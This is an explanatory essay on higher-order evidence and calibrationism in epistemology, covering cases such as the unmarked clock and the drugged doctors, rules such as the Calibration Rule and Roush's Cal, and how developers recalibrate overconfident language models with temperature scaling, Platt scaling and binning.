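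With the round numbers used here, Chloe's confidence in 18 violates Trust. She has no confidence in that position, but she thinks the hand may be at 19, in which case she should be 0.25 confident in 18. The violation comes from the simplifying assumption that she can rule out every position more than a minute away. If her confidence instead halved with each minute of distance from 20, her confidence in 18 would satisfy Trust, and her confidence in 20 would still exceed her estimate of what it should be.

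### Evidence that predictably misleads

Chloe is not akratic in the stricter sense of being highly confident of something and also highly confident that she shouldn't be. Horowitz's dartboard, a case modeled on the clock, does produce akrasia in this sense. A dart can stick only at the points of a grid, and the viewer can't tell the point it hit from the four points next to it, so she should give each of those five points a probability of 0.2. If the dart lands in the middle of the board, she should be 0.8 confident that it is on the "ring" of four points around the one it hit. But if it is on the ring, the five points she can't tell apart include only one ring point, and she should be only 0.2 confident that it is on the ring. She is therefore 0.8 confident that the dart is on the ring and 0.8 confident that her confidence in this should be 0.2.

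Horowitz accepts this as rational because the evidence is what she calls "falsity-guiding". It strongly supports the claim that the dart is in the ring only when the dart is in the center and the claim is therefore false. The viewer can work this out in advance, so she has good reason not to match her confidence to her estimate of what the evidence supports. Evidence normally favors the truth. Clues that strongly support a suspect's guilt are more common when he is guilty, so a detective who thinks her clues point to innocence has a reason to doubt his guilt. According to *Has Horowitz Split Level-Splitting?*, Horowitz therefore thinks that splitting the levels is irrational in most cases but required in a few.

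The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that John Hawthorne, Yoaav Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio find Horowitz's condition too narrow, as does Weatherson. Elga's version of the clock seems to support them. The hand is at 17, and the viewer should be 99% confident of the claim that it is at 16, 17 or 18, with her confidence divided about equally among the three. If the hand is at 16 or 18, she should be only about 66% confident of that claim. She is therefore 99% confident of the claim and about two-thirds confident that she should be only 66% confident of it. Yet her evidence is not falsity-guiding, because the right confidence is at least 66% whenever the claim is true and at most about a third when it is false. A defender of Horowitz could reply that the conflict is milder than on the dartboard, since the viewer should be fairly confident of the claim either way. That would be a reason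 to treat severe akrasia differently, but the viewer's mismatch would still be rational without falsity-guiding evidence.

### Can rational thinkers be unsure what their evidence supports?

All these cases assume that a rational person can be unsure what her evidence is or what it supports. Robert Stalnaker, Smithies, Bernhard Salow and Skipper reject that assumption, so they can keep Rational Reflection. Salow argues that the conception of evidence behind the clock puzzle would also permit biased inquiry.

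One way to reject the set-up is to say that Chloe's evidence is a blurred appearance that she could have had with the hand at any of the three positions. Suppose this appearance occurs twice as often with the hand at 20 as at either 19 or 21. She should then be 0.5 confident in 20 wherever the hand really is. Although she is unsure where the hand is, she knows that 0.5 is the right confidence, so her confidence matches her estimate of what it should be. Christensen's version assumes instead that each position looks slightly different and justifies slightly different confidences. Christensen argues that even an ideal viewer who never misreads her own experience would not be certain of the position, because she has no grounds for being certain that she hasn't misread her experience this time.

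McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, also disputes how Christensen and Elga describe an ideal viewer. McCutcheon argues that ideal agents are subject to random but not systematic error, and that Christensen's and Elga's criticisms of Rational Reflection fail because they ignore this.

Skipper has to explain how someone who is certain of what she should believe can still learn from a warning. He distinguishes what the first-order evidence supports from what the total evidence supports. For example, Miss Modest thinks she is more intelligent than average. She is evenly split on whether her first-order evidence supports 80% or 90% confidence, so her confidence is 85%. Then she reads that most people overrate themselves. She is now evenly split between 20% and 30%, so she lowers her confidence to 25%. At each stage, she can be certain that her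 total evidence supports exactly the confidence she has, because that confidence already reflects her doubts about the first-order evidence.

Dorst had already objected to a similar strategy on the grounds that allowing properly for one's own mistakes is also difficult, and people often do it badly. By that reasoning, Miss Modest should also wonder whether 25% is the right allowance. The objection seems strong in ordinary life, where people have no exact figure for how far to distrust themselves. It is weaker when a long error record supplies one.

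### A model that is never underconfident

A language model might describe its confidence much as Chloe would, as sometimes too high and never too low. But that description also fits Elga's example of Pangloss, who is 99% confident that peace talks will succeed, although he knows that he is often irrationally overconfident about good outcomes and never underconfident. Elga thinks that Pangloss is unreasonable and Chloe is not, because of what each should believe on the supposition that a lower confidence is rational. That supposition is evidence about where the hand is in Chloe's case, but supposing that the rational confidence is 66% gives Pangloss no sign that the talks will succeed, so he should then be about 66% confident. Christensen similarly argues that typical akratic beliefs are irrational, but not because of akrasia as such.

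In the contract example, suppose the model divides its probability equally between two possibilities, that the wording and the law support a confidence of 0.95 in "yes" and that they support 0.55. To stay at 0.95 overall, it would have to be at least 0.90 confident that the clause is enforceable even supposing that the evidence supports only 0.55. Nothing about the contract justifies that. Like Pangloss, the model should average the two figures and move to 0.75.

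The model's error record differs from Chloe's worry in a more basic way. She wonders whether 0.5 is more than her evidence justifies, whereas the record concerns how often the model's answers were true. The model's 0.95 was too low for each of the 30 right answers, since a confidence of 1 would have been closer to the truth, but the record shows that it was too high on average over the 40 answers at that level.

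If Chloe kept a similar record, she should expect the hand to be where she put 0.5 about half the time. She therefore expects to be well calibrated, even though she suspects that 0.5 is often more than her evidence justifies. If her confidence always matched exactly what her evidence justified, the hand would be there every time, and her record would give her a reason to raise her confidence. By contrast, the model got fewer answers right than its confidence implied, which is a reason to lower its confidence whatever it believes about the quality of its reasoning. Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, compares a person's initial confidence to a thermometer reading, which is still useful if we know that the thermometer reads too high in direct sunlight.

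The model also needs only one step to correct for its record, unlike Chloe, whose adjustments are futile. Once it has lowered its confidence from 0.95 to 0.75, the record gives it no reason to go lower, because 75% of such answers are right. It may still doubt that 0.75 is exactly what its evidence supports, but like Ava, it has no particular reason to think the figure is too high.

A model could be in Chloe's position if someone showed it a photograph of an unmarked dial and the right confidence depended on exactly where the hand was. The model might then be rational to keep a confidence that it thought was probably too high. By contrast, whether a contract clause is enforceable doesn't depend on how confident the model should be in it.

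## Two reasoners told they are right 60% of the time

If an error record is a reason to lower one's confidence, we also need a rule for how far to lower it. Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, test such rules on an anesthesiologist, Anton, who is choosing between two doses of a painkiller, A and B. The medical evidence is complex, but anyone who evaluates it correctly can tell which dose is right. Anton does so and becomes highly confident in B. Then Sam, a chef, confesses that he put reason-distorting mushrooms in Anton's frittata, and says that doctors in this condition prescribe the right dose only 60% of the time. The mushrooms were actually ordinary porcini, but neither man has any reason to suspect this. Anton's colleague Ana has studied the same medical evidence, reasoned badly and concluded that the right dose is A. Sam tells her the same thing he told Anton.

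Calibrationists think Anton and Ana should match their confidence to their expected reliability, but disagree about how. Under Roger White's Calibration Rule, also called Guess Calibration, each doctor should have 0.6 confidence in their own conclusion. Sliwa and Horowitz instead propose Evidential Calibration, which assigns 0.6 to whichever dose the evidence actually favors. Under Sherrilyn Roush's rule, Cal, each doctor's confidence should equal how often such conclusions are right when doctors hold them with the same initial confidence. The table assumes that both doctors started at 0.9 and that Sam's figure applies at that level of confidence.

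| Rule | Anton, who concluded B | Ana, who concluded A |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration Rule | 0.6 in B | 0.6 in A |
| Evidential Calibration | 0.6 in B | 0.6 in B |
| Cal | 0.6 in B | 0.6 in A |

### The Calibration Rule

White asks us to treat our own conclusions like thermometer readings. He uses "reliability" to mean a propensity to get things right, which can differ from the track record, since even a good thermometer may give a run of bad readings by chance. Someone who is unsure how reliable she is should average the possible values, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is. If Ana thought it equally likely that the mushrooms left her 50% or 70% reliable, her expected reliability would be 60%.

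The rule is easy to follow, because Anton and Ana need to know only what they concluded and what Sam told them. They can also be certain that they have followed it, so they aren't left doubting whether their new confidence is rational. But the rule doesn't depend on how well they reasoned. Anton read the evidence correctly and Ana didn't, yet under the rule, their new confidence is equally rational.

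Sliwa and Horowitz think the problem is clearer in a case without mushrooms. Suppose a woman has never misjudged her evidence and has no reason to think she will today. Her evidence supports a claim to degree 0.8, so she expects to be 80% reliable. This time she misreads it and becomes 0.8 confident that the claim is false. Her confidence satisfies the Calibration Rule because it matches her expected reliability, even though her evidence supports the claim to degree 0.8.

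Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, raises a worry like Kelly's, that the rule makes rationality "too cheap". Suppose someone obeys the rule and is highly confident of a conclusion. Her expected reliability must be high, or she would be breaking the rule, and under the rule this makes her high confidence rational. Obeying the rule therefore seems to be all that rationality requires. Schoenfield accepts that there are ways to resist this argument, but she thinks they leave far too few cases in which someone could obey the rule and still be irrational.

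Christensen replies that a rule can state one requirement of rationality without stating all of them. His example is Jocko, who irrationally believes that all black cats bring bad luck. When Jocko meets a black cat, Fluffy, consistency requires him to think that Fluffy brings bad luck. That belief is irrational too, but there is nothing wrong with requiring consistency. Similarly, Ana responds properly to Sam's report by moving to 0.6, but she still needs to correct her original mistake. Christensen says that rationality requires people to be good thermometers as well as to treat themselves as thermometers.

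This seems a good answer to the objection that the Calibration Rule makes rationality too easy to achieve, but it makes the rule less ambitious. The rule would then describe how someone should respond to a warning, but not what she should believe given all her evidence. Some calibrationists want a stronger rule. Steel (2015) argues that people should adopt the level of confidence that the higher-order evidence alone indicates, whatever the first-order evidence is.

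### Independence and Kelly's complaint

Calibrationists, like other defenders of defeat, rely on Independence to stop people from using reasoning that has been called into question as evidence of its own reliability. Without Independence, Anton could dismiss Sam's warning by citing the chart, and Aisha could dismiss the warning she received by citing her gauges.

Christensen uses a logic puzzle to explain why Anton must set something aside, not just weigh the chart against the warning. A perfectly reliable source tells Alison that Karla went to a party if and only if Kayla didn't, and that either Kayla went or the twins Layla and Lola both did. Alison correctly infers that if Layla didn't go, Karla didn't either. Her friend Ben, who is at least as good at such puzzles, accepts both facts but denies that the conclusion follows. Alison could use her proof to show that Ben is wrong. Statistics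 about Ben's excellent record wouldn't weaken the proof, because a valid argument remains valid whatever premises we add to it, so his disagreement can count for something only if she sets the proof aside.

Kelly objects that setting the chart aside throws away good evidence. In *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, Ye illustrates the problem with a detective who believes that Jack is a murderer because Jack's guilt best explains the fingerprints and the testimony. The detective then learns that a drug has made his judgments about homicides no better than coin flips. The drug doesn't change what best explains the fingerprints, and it isn't evidence that Jack is innocent.

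Kelly also points out that people who set their evidence aside can reinforce one another's mistakes. Suppose a third doctor has eaten the same frittata and, like Ana, wrongly concludes A. If both doses were equally likely beforehand and the two doctors make mistakes independently, the chance that A is right given that both chose it is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. If Ana sets the chart aside, she should then become more confident in the wrong dose, although the chart rules it out.

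A calibrationist can reply by distinguishing between having good evidence and being in a position to use it. Ana's chart would correct her only if she read it properly, and she has just learned that she may not be able to. González de Prado, in *Dispossessing Defeat*, argues that becoming cautious because of misleading self-doubt is not in itself a failure to respond properly to one's reasons. This makes Independence less puzzling, but Anton still gives up a correct and well-founded conclusion because of a false story about mushrooms.

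It is also hard to say how much Anton should set aside. He shouldn't ignore every fact about his reasoning, because some, such as how complicated the calculation was, help him judge how likely a mistake is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christensen and Katia Vavova separate two versions of Independence. One requires people to lower their confidence unless they have independent grounds for trusting themselves, which leads to skepticism about any subject so basic that they would have nothing left to check themselves with. The other requires them to lower it only as far as they have independent grounds for thinking they are mistaken. Sam's report and a language model's error record both provide such grounds, so the less demanding version is enough here.

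### Evidential Calibration

Sliwa and Horowitz want a rule that uses both the chart and the warning. Under their rule, Evidential Calibration, when a person's evidence favors a claim over its negation, her confidence in the claim should equal the expected reliability of her educated guess that it is true. Evidence favors a claim when it makes it rational to be more confident in the claim than in its negation. An educated guess is the answer she would give if she had to choose, whether or not she believes it.

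Both doctors' evidence favors B, so both should be 0.6 confident in B. The rule thus explains what Ana did wrong. It also blocks bootstrapping, as the defeat view does in Aisha's case.

But Anton is in a position like Chloe's with the unmarked clock. He can't be sure that he has read the chart correctly, so he should be 0.6 confident that it favors B and 0.4 confident that it favors A. The right confidence in B is 0.6 if the chart favors B and 0.4 if it favors A. His estimate of the right confidence is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, lower than his actual confidence of 0.6. Sliwa and Horowitz accept this mild form of akrasia as rational.

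The main objection is that Ana can't follow the rule. She thinks the evidence favors A, so if she tries to follow it, she will put 0.6 on A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* notes that Sam's report gives her no way to correct herself, because it is about how often doctors are right, not which dose the chart supports. If she did put 0.6 on B while still judging that the evidence favors A, she would be treating her own judgment as worse than a coin flip. Schoenfield sees no good reason to require that of someone who expects to be right 60% of the time.

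We can compare the two rules by scoring 100 doctors in this condition on the squared gap between confidence and truth, as before. Under the Calibration Rule, 60 doctors are 0.6 confident in the right dose and 40 are 0.4 confident in it, which gives an average score of 0.24. If all 100 managed to follow Evidential Calibration, each would be 0.6 confident in the right dose, for a better score of 0.16. But a doctor who could always tell which dose the evidence favored could be certain of that dose and score a perfect 0, so she would have no reason to stop at 0.6.

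Sliwa and Horowitz could reply that they are describing an ideally rational person, not giving instructions, and that Ana falls short of the ideal, as people often do when they misread evidence. But then it is unclear why the ideal should combine what the evidence actually supports with how reliable people expect to be. Anton ate only porcini, so his reliability is unimpaired. A standard based on what the evidence actually supports and how reliable he actually is would let him stay highly confident in B.

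Evidential Calibration also ignores how strongly the evidence favors an answer. Anton should be 0.6 confident in B whether the chart supports it to degree 0.7 or 0.99. Sliwa and Horowitz defend this by comparing it to mathematics, where premises support a theorem as strongly as possible, yet a long proof is as open to self-doubt as any other reasoning. Christensen prefers a model that takes strength into account. He starts with the exact confidence the first-order evidence supports, then asks how confident to be in a claim when a reasoner with the same weaknesses has that much confidence in it. His model also covers someone who knows about the drug before she starts reasoning and so never forms an opinion without taking it into account. But Ana couldn't apply it either, because she would have to know what her chart supports.

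### Roush's Cal

Roush's rule starts from the confidence a person actually has. Cr is again her confidence, and Ch(*q*) is the objective probability of a claim *q*. Her calibration curve gives the objective probability of *q* when she is confident in it to degree *x*. If that probability is *y*, then Ch(*q* | Cr(*q*) = *x*) = *y*. Cal requires that

Cr(*q* | Cr(*q*) = *x* and Ch(*q* | Cr(*q*) = *x*) = *y*) = *y*

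This follows from a widely accepted principle about chance, David Lewis's Principal Principle, which requires that Cr(*q* | Ch(*q*) = *y*) = *y*. For example, supposing that a bent coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, one's confidence in heads should be 0.7. With Anton's numbers, the derivation goes as follows:

1. Anton supposes that his confidence in B is 0.9.
2. He also supposes that when his confidence in B is 0.9, the objective probability of B is 0.6.
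3. From these two suppositions, he infers that the objective probability of B is 0.6.
4. By the Principal Principle, extended from chance to other objective probabilities, his confidence in B on that supposition should be 0.6.
5. His confidence in B, given the suppositions in steps 1 and 2, should therefore be 0.6. Replacing 0.9 with *x* and 0.6 with *y* gives Cal.

Conditionalization means that when you learn something, you adopt the confidence you previously had on the supposition that it was true. If people also revise their beliefs this way, Anton's confidence should move to 0.6 when he learns these two facts.

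Step 3 is the least secure. The probability of rain given dark clouds may be 0.6, but someone who sees dark clouds shouldn't settle on 0.6 if she also has a barometer reading that points to dry weather. Anton can take 0.6 as the probability of B only if he has no usable information about B beyond his own confidence, and his chart seems to be such information. Roush needs to say either that Anton's 0.9 already reflects whatever he could get from the chart, or that he must set the chart aside for now. Her rule therefore doesn't avoid the dispute about Independence.

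Ana can follow Cal, unlike Evidential Calibration, because she needs to know only her own confidence and her curve. Cal also uses more information than a single reliability figure. Christensen describes a forecaster who is planning a picnic for tomorrow and is 0.6 confident that it will rain. She then learns that wishful thinking often distorts her forecasts, so she should raise her confidence in rain. A curve for such forecasts would show that rain is more common than she predicts, but a report that she is right 60% of the time would not.

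Cal can require someone to switch answers. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst reports a test in which 200 people guessed which of two cities had more people. They were 75% confident on average but right only 45% of the time. If one of these people were also right 45% of the time when she was 75% confident, Cal would require her to become 55% confident in the city she had rejected.

But people rarely know their curves. Dorst's figures describe a group, and an individual may do better or worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody lives long enough to collect enough evidence to be certain of one person's curve on one claim in particular circumstances. Anton has only Sam's overall figure of 60%, which could combine a rate of 70% among confident doctors with 50% among hesitant ones. He can still average the curves he thinks possible, as White's rule allows for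 reliability. A language model can answer thousands of questions with known answers, so its curve is easier to measure than a person's, and developers use such measurements to rescale models' probabilities. But the curve covers a group of questions, and someone still has to decide which group a new question belongs to.

### The base-rate objection

*The Fallacy of Calibrationism* (Isaacs, 2021) objects that calibrationism relies on the base-rate fallacy, which means ignoring how common something is. Suppose 1% of patients have a certain allergy, and a doctor is right 90% of the time whether or not a patient has it. She concludes that a new patient has the allergy. Since she is 90% reliable, she might apply the Calibration Rule and become 0.9 confident.

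That would be far too high. Among 1,000 patients, 10 have the allergy, and she correctly identifies 9 of them. Of the 990 without it, she wrongly concludes that 99 have it. She therefore concludes "allergic" 108 times and is right 9 times, so her confidence should be 9/108, or about 8%. When she concludes that a patient is not allergic, she is right 891 times out of 892. Her overall accuracy of 90% averages these two very different rates.

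Calibrationists can account for this by defining reliability more carefully. According to Sliwa and Horowitz, White's reasoning about instruments uses the expected reliability of a process given the particular outcome it produced. For the conclusion "allergic", that is 8%. Elga's version uses the probability of being right conditional on the circumstances, which can include the rarity of the allergy. The calibration curve in Cal already reflects the base rate if it was measured on similar patients. A curve measured in a clinic where half the patients had the allergy would be at 90% for the same conclusion, and applying it to the general population would reintroduce the base-rate fallacy.

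Base rates could also help Ana. Suppose hospital records show that B is the right dose for 90% of patients like hers, and that doctors who have eaten the mushrooms are right 60% of the time whichever dose is right. If one of these doctors concludes A, the probability of A is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36), or about 0.14. Ana, who concluded A, should therefore be about 0.86 confident in B, even without finding the mistake in her reasoning. Anton, who concluded B, should be about 0.93 confident in it.

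A critic could ask why Anton may use the hospital records but not the chart. If he counted everything the chart establishes, the probability of B before Sam's report would be 1, and no report about mushrooms could lower it. A calibrationist has to answer that the records don't depend on the reasoning that the mushrooms might have distorted, while Anton's reading of the chart does. So the objection rules out using overall accuracy as one's confidence in every conclusion. Whether it is a more serious problem for calibrationism depends on whether Independence is defensible.

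### The contract clause again

In the contract example, the Calibration Rule gives 0.70 if reliability means the model's average over all legal questions, and 0.75 if it means the share of right answers at a token confidence of 0.95. Cal gives 0.75 because it uses the calibration curve. Evidential Calibration also gives 0.70 or 0.75, and it assigns that confidence to "yes" because we have supposed that the law favors "yes". If the law had favored "no", the model would have had to put the same confidence in "no", although it could not have learned from its error record that the law favored "no".

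Base rates support 0.75 over 0.70, because the model's confidence is part of the outcome whose reliability is in question. But they may support a different number instead. The 40 earlier answers at 0.95 include both "yes" and "no" answers, and if most of the clauses people ask about are unenforceable, "yes" may be right less than 75% of the time. A narrower group of questions, such as those about employment contracts, might give another figure.

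Lowering the model's confidence from 0.95 matters much more than choosing between 0.70 and 0.75. Over the 40 answers the model gave at 0.95, its average squared error was 0.2275. It would have been 0.1900 at a confidence of 0.70 and 0.1875 at 0.75.

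## Rescaling a model's probabilities after training

Developers often recalibrate an overconfident model without asking what it would be rational for the model to believe. To do this, they collect answers whose correctness they can check, fit a formula that converts the model's confidence into an estimate of how often it is right, and apply the formula to new answers. Recalibration uses the same two inputs as Roush's Cal, a confidence and a record of how often answers at that confidence are right, so it looks like calibrationism put into practice.

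### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and binning

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared several methods, all of which leave the network's weights fixed and fit the correction to examples that the network did not train on. The simplest is temperature scaling. A network computes a raw score *z*, called a logit, for each option, then turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same positive number *T*:

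*p*(option *k*) = exp(*z*ₖ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly over the options, and one below 1 concentrates it. The developer chooses the temperature that maximizes the overall probability of the right answers in the checked examples.

With only two options, dividing the scores by *T* also divides the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by *T*. In the contract example, a token confidence of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 and log-odds of 2.94. Dividing the log-odds by a temperature of 2.68 gives 1.10, which means odds of 3 to 1 and a confidence of 0.75.

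That temperature suits the answers at 0.95, but the developer has to use one temperature for all of them. Suppose the model's other 60 legal answers, of which 40 were right, all had a token confidence of 0.80. A temperature of 2.68 would lower that confidence to 0.63, which is too low, since 67% were right. The best compromise over all 100 answers is a temperature of about 2.44.

Platt scaling avoids the compromise by using two numbers. It multiplies the log-odds by *a* and then adds *b*. With *a* = 0.26 and *b* = 0.33, it gives the right figure for both groups. Temperature scaling is the special case in which *b* is zero.

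Binning, which needs no formula, sorts the checked answers into ranges of confidence, or bins, and replaces every confidence in a bin with the share of answers in that bin that were right. Isotonic regression is a version of binning that also chooses the bins from the data and requires that a higher original confidence never get a lower corrected one.

| Correction | 40 answers at 0.95 | 60 answers at 0.80 |
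|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 2.44 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Platt scaling | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| One bin | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Two bins | 0.75 | 0.67 |

With a single bin, every legal answer gets 0.70, as it does under the Calibration Rule when reliability means the model's overall average. With more bins, the corrected probabilities approximate the calibration curve that Cal uses. Narrow bins need many checked answers, because with only ten answers in a bin, the share that are right has a standard error of about 0.14. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling estimate the same curve from less data by assuming its shape.

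In practice, a method that could follow the curve may end up close to the cruder rule. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, applied isotonic regression to the confidence levels that 11 small models stated on two sets of questions. The regression merged an average of 20.2 distinct levels into 5.3, and in the worst cases into one. No method of this kind exists for Evidential Calibration, because checked answers show how often a model is right but not which answer the wording of a new contract favors.

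### Why the ranking stays the same

Applying a single temperature never changes which answer ranks first, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number and converting them to probabilities keeps them in the same order. In the contract example, the log-odds of "no" are −2.94. A temperature of 2.68 makes them −1.10, so the probability of "no" rises from 0.05 to 0.25 and "yes" still leads. A very high temperature would bring both probabilities close to 0.5 without reversing their order. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) applied temperature scaling to two large open models' yes-or-no judgments about whether one thing directly causes another. Higher temperatures made one of the models, Gemma-31B, better calibrated, but all its wrong judgments stayed wrong.

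For the same reason, temperature scaling cannot move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it when there are only two possibilities, such as an answer being right or wrong. Shen proves that no temperature can calibrate a model whose confidence is always above 0.5 but whose accuracy is below 0.5. Eight of his 22 combinations of model and task hit this limit. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was right on 22% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Its ECE was 0.283 with the best temperature and 0.060 with Platt scaling.

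Cal sometimes requires a change that temperature scaling cannot make. In Dorst's test about cities, for example, it would require an overconfident guesser to lower her confidence from 0.75 to 0.45. Platt scaling with a negative *b* could make that change.

Recalibration also does little for discrimination. Shen proves that any correction that preserves the order of confidences leaves AUROC unchanged. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, therefore left models' stated confidence uncorrected, since his main measure was AUROC. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the best temperature for one model's confidence on medical questions was 47.9. It compressed confidences between 0.5 and 1 into the range from 0.50 to 0.62 without changing their order. At that temperature, 0.95 becomes 0.52.

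We can measure how much this matters by splitting the average squared error into parts. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) does this for several confidence measures. The error equals the calibration error, minus the resolution, plus a term that depends only on the overall share of right answers. Resolution measures how far the shares of right answers at different confidence levels differ from the overall share. For the 100 legal answers, the calculation is 0.027 − 0.002 + 0.210 = 0.235. A perfect correction removes the 0.027 and leaves 0.208. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.70 leaves 0.210, which is almost as good, because the model's confidence barely distinguished right legal answers from wrong ones.

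Discrimination is therefore the better property to start with. Alves and Vermeersch trained a probe on a small open model, mostly on reading-comprehension questions, and compared it with the model's stated confidence. The probe was worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.22 against 0.07, but had about five times the resolution. A developer could rescale the probe's output to make it well calibrated while keeping its resolution, but no rescaling would raise the stated confidence to the same resolution.

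### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues corrected networks that classify images and documents. Older networks were well calibrated, but newer, more accurate ones were overconfident. A 110-layer network that sorted pictures into 100 categories had an ECE of 16.5%, which a single temperature reduced to 1.3%. A correction with thousands of adjustable numbers overfitted the checked examples and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

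A language model's probabilities often need little correction right after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune the model to follow instructions and produce answers that people prefer. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite, was an early source for the finding that this fine-tuning makes calibration worse even when accuracy improves.

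Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some set of questions and right on 60% of them. Lowering its probabilities on those questions would improve its predictions of the training text, so pretraining should teach it to do so if the adjustment is easy to learn. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. They conjecture that pretraining finds the easy adjustments, and support this with partial proofs and experiments.

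The experiments measured each model's confidence by asking it the same question many times, grouping answers with the same meaning, and taking the share in the largest group. "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as one answer. Pretrained models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were reliably well calibrated on four datasets when they answered in a word or a sentence. Fine-tuned models were not, and neither were pretrained models that reasoned step by step first. The result for step-by-step reasoning fits the theory, because a model can adjust its probabilities only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer.

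In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used multiple-choice exam questions to measure the change in token probabilities for six recent open models. The fine-tuned Qwen3 30B, tested in the usual chat format, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.137, compared with 0.040 for the pretrained version, although accuracy rose from 81% to 83%. For Gemma 3 4B, the ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.421. Fine-tuning accounted for most of the average increase in ECE, and the chat format for a small part.

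They also found that the models were more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when a user offered it. They measured confidence as the probability of the word "true" when a model was asked whether the answer was correct. The average difference was 0.158, and the difference for GPT-5.2 was 0.076. A correction fitted to answers presented one way may therefore be wrong for answers presented another way.

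If pretrained models are better calibrated, a developer can use one to correct a fine-tuned model's confidence without any checked answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used the much smaller Gemma 3 12B to correct GPT-4o, reducing its ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%. *DiCal* (2026) presents another method that leaves a fine-tuned model's weights unchanged, and warns that better calibration may lead people to trust answers that are still wrong.

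### New kinds of questions

Corrections work well on current models when the new questions resemble the checked ones. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested five open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families on three sets of math problems. The best temperatures for the final answer's token probabilities ranged from 1.67 to 4.48, all above 1, which means that all the models were overconfident. On the hardest set, Llama 3.1 8B got 35% of the problems right and had an ECE of 0.622. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.091, while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.064. As few as 50 checked answers were enough for a large improvement.

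The choice of method can matter too. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), Platt scaling, binning and isotonic regression gave nearly the same results on models that revise code, while temperature scaling was generally ineffective.

Ma and colleagues then applied each correction to questions or models they had not fitted it to. The table shows the change in ECE compared with no correction, so a positive number means the correction made calibration worse.

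| Correction fitted to | Applied to | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, easier problems | Llama, harder problems | −0.083 | −0.209 |
| Llama, harder problems | Llama, easier problems | +0.213 | +0.189 |
| Qwen, easier problems | Llama, easier problems | +0.658 | +0.458 |

A correction fitted to hard problems lowers confidence too much on easy ones. The result in the last row is much worse. Llama got 82% of the easier problems right and had an ECE of 0.166 before the correction. The correction raised its ECE by 0.658 to about 0.82, the value expected if the model had almost no confidence in any of its answers.

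Shen found similar differences between tasks. The best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on science exam questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. The first would leave a confidence of 0.95 at 0.95, and the second would lower it to 0.58. In the cases where temperature scaling could work at all, using one temperature for every model and task left an average ECE of 0.157. Using a separate temperature for each task lowered it only to 0.155, while using one for each combination of model and task lowered it to 0.072.

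A correction taken from another study can also make forecasts worse. Earlier researchers had found that language models' forecasts stay too close to 0.5 and had multiplied the log-odds by √3 to compensate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same factor to its own forecasts, and their average squared error rose slightly, from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) predicts that corrected confidence will remain reliable on new data from the same distribution, and these results give little reason to expect it to be reliable on other data. In the contract example, 0.75 is a good estimate if the new question is like the 40 that produced it. The correction can't detect when a question is different, because its only input is the number 0.95.

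### Where the corrected confidence is

After the correction, a user of the contract model sees 0.75, but the model still computes 0.95. Its weights and internal states are the same as before, so if it then drafts a letter to the employer, it will write the same letter unless someone puts the 0.75 into its prompt. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) claims that fitting a temperature to a new domain "adjusts the model's beliefs". This seems wrong when the correction is a separate step that only changes a reported number.

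The whole system, including the model, the correction and whatever acts on the result, is a better candidate for a calibrationist. In one of Shen's examples, Qwen2.5-14B answered a legal question about domestic violence with a stated confidence of 0.90. Platt scaling lowered this to 0.696, just under the threshold of 0.702, so the procedure referred the question to a human. The model's answer was wrong. Similarly, a system that used 0.75 would pay for the lawyer's check on the contract answer. If a system's confidence is whatever guides its decisions, this system's confidence is 0.75, but only for decisions that use the corrected number. A system that paid for the check and also sent the employer an unqualified letter would be acting on two different levels of confidence.

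Even so, the success of recalibration is weak evidence for calibrationism. Calibrationists and steadfast theorists disagree about whether someone who has read the evidence correctly should set it aside because of a warning. Recalibration adjusts the model's probabilities without using the evidence behind them, just as the nurse hears Anya's answer without seeing the chart. A steadfast theorist can agree that the nurse should go by Anya's record while insisting that Anya should stay sure of the dose. A calibrationist could reply that the model can't distinguish its good readings of the law from its bad ones, so it is no better placed than the nurse. That may be true, but it is the old argument for Independence, and temperature scaling's success in lowering ECE doesn't strengthen it.

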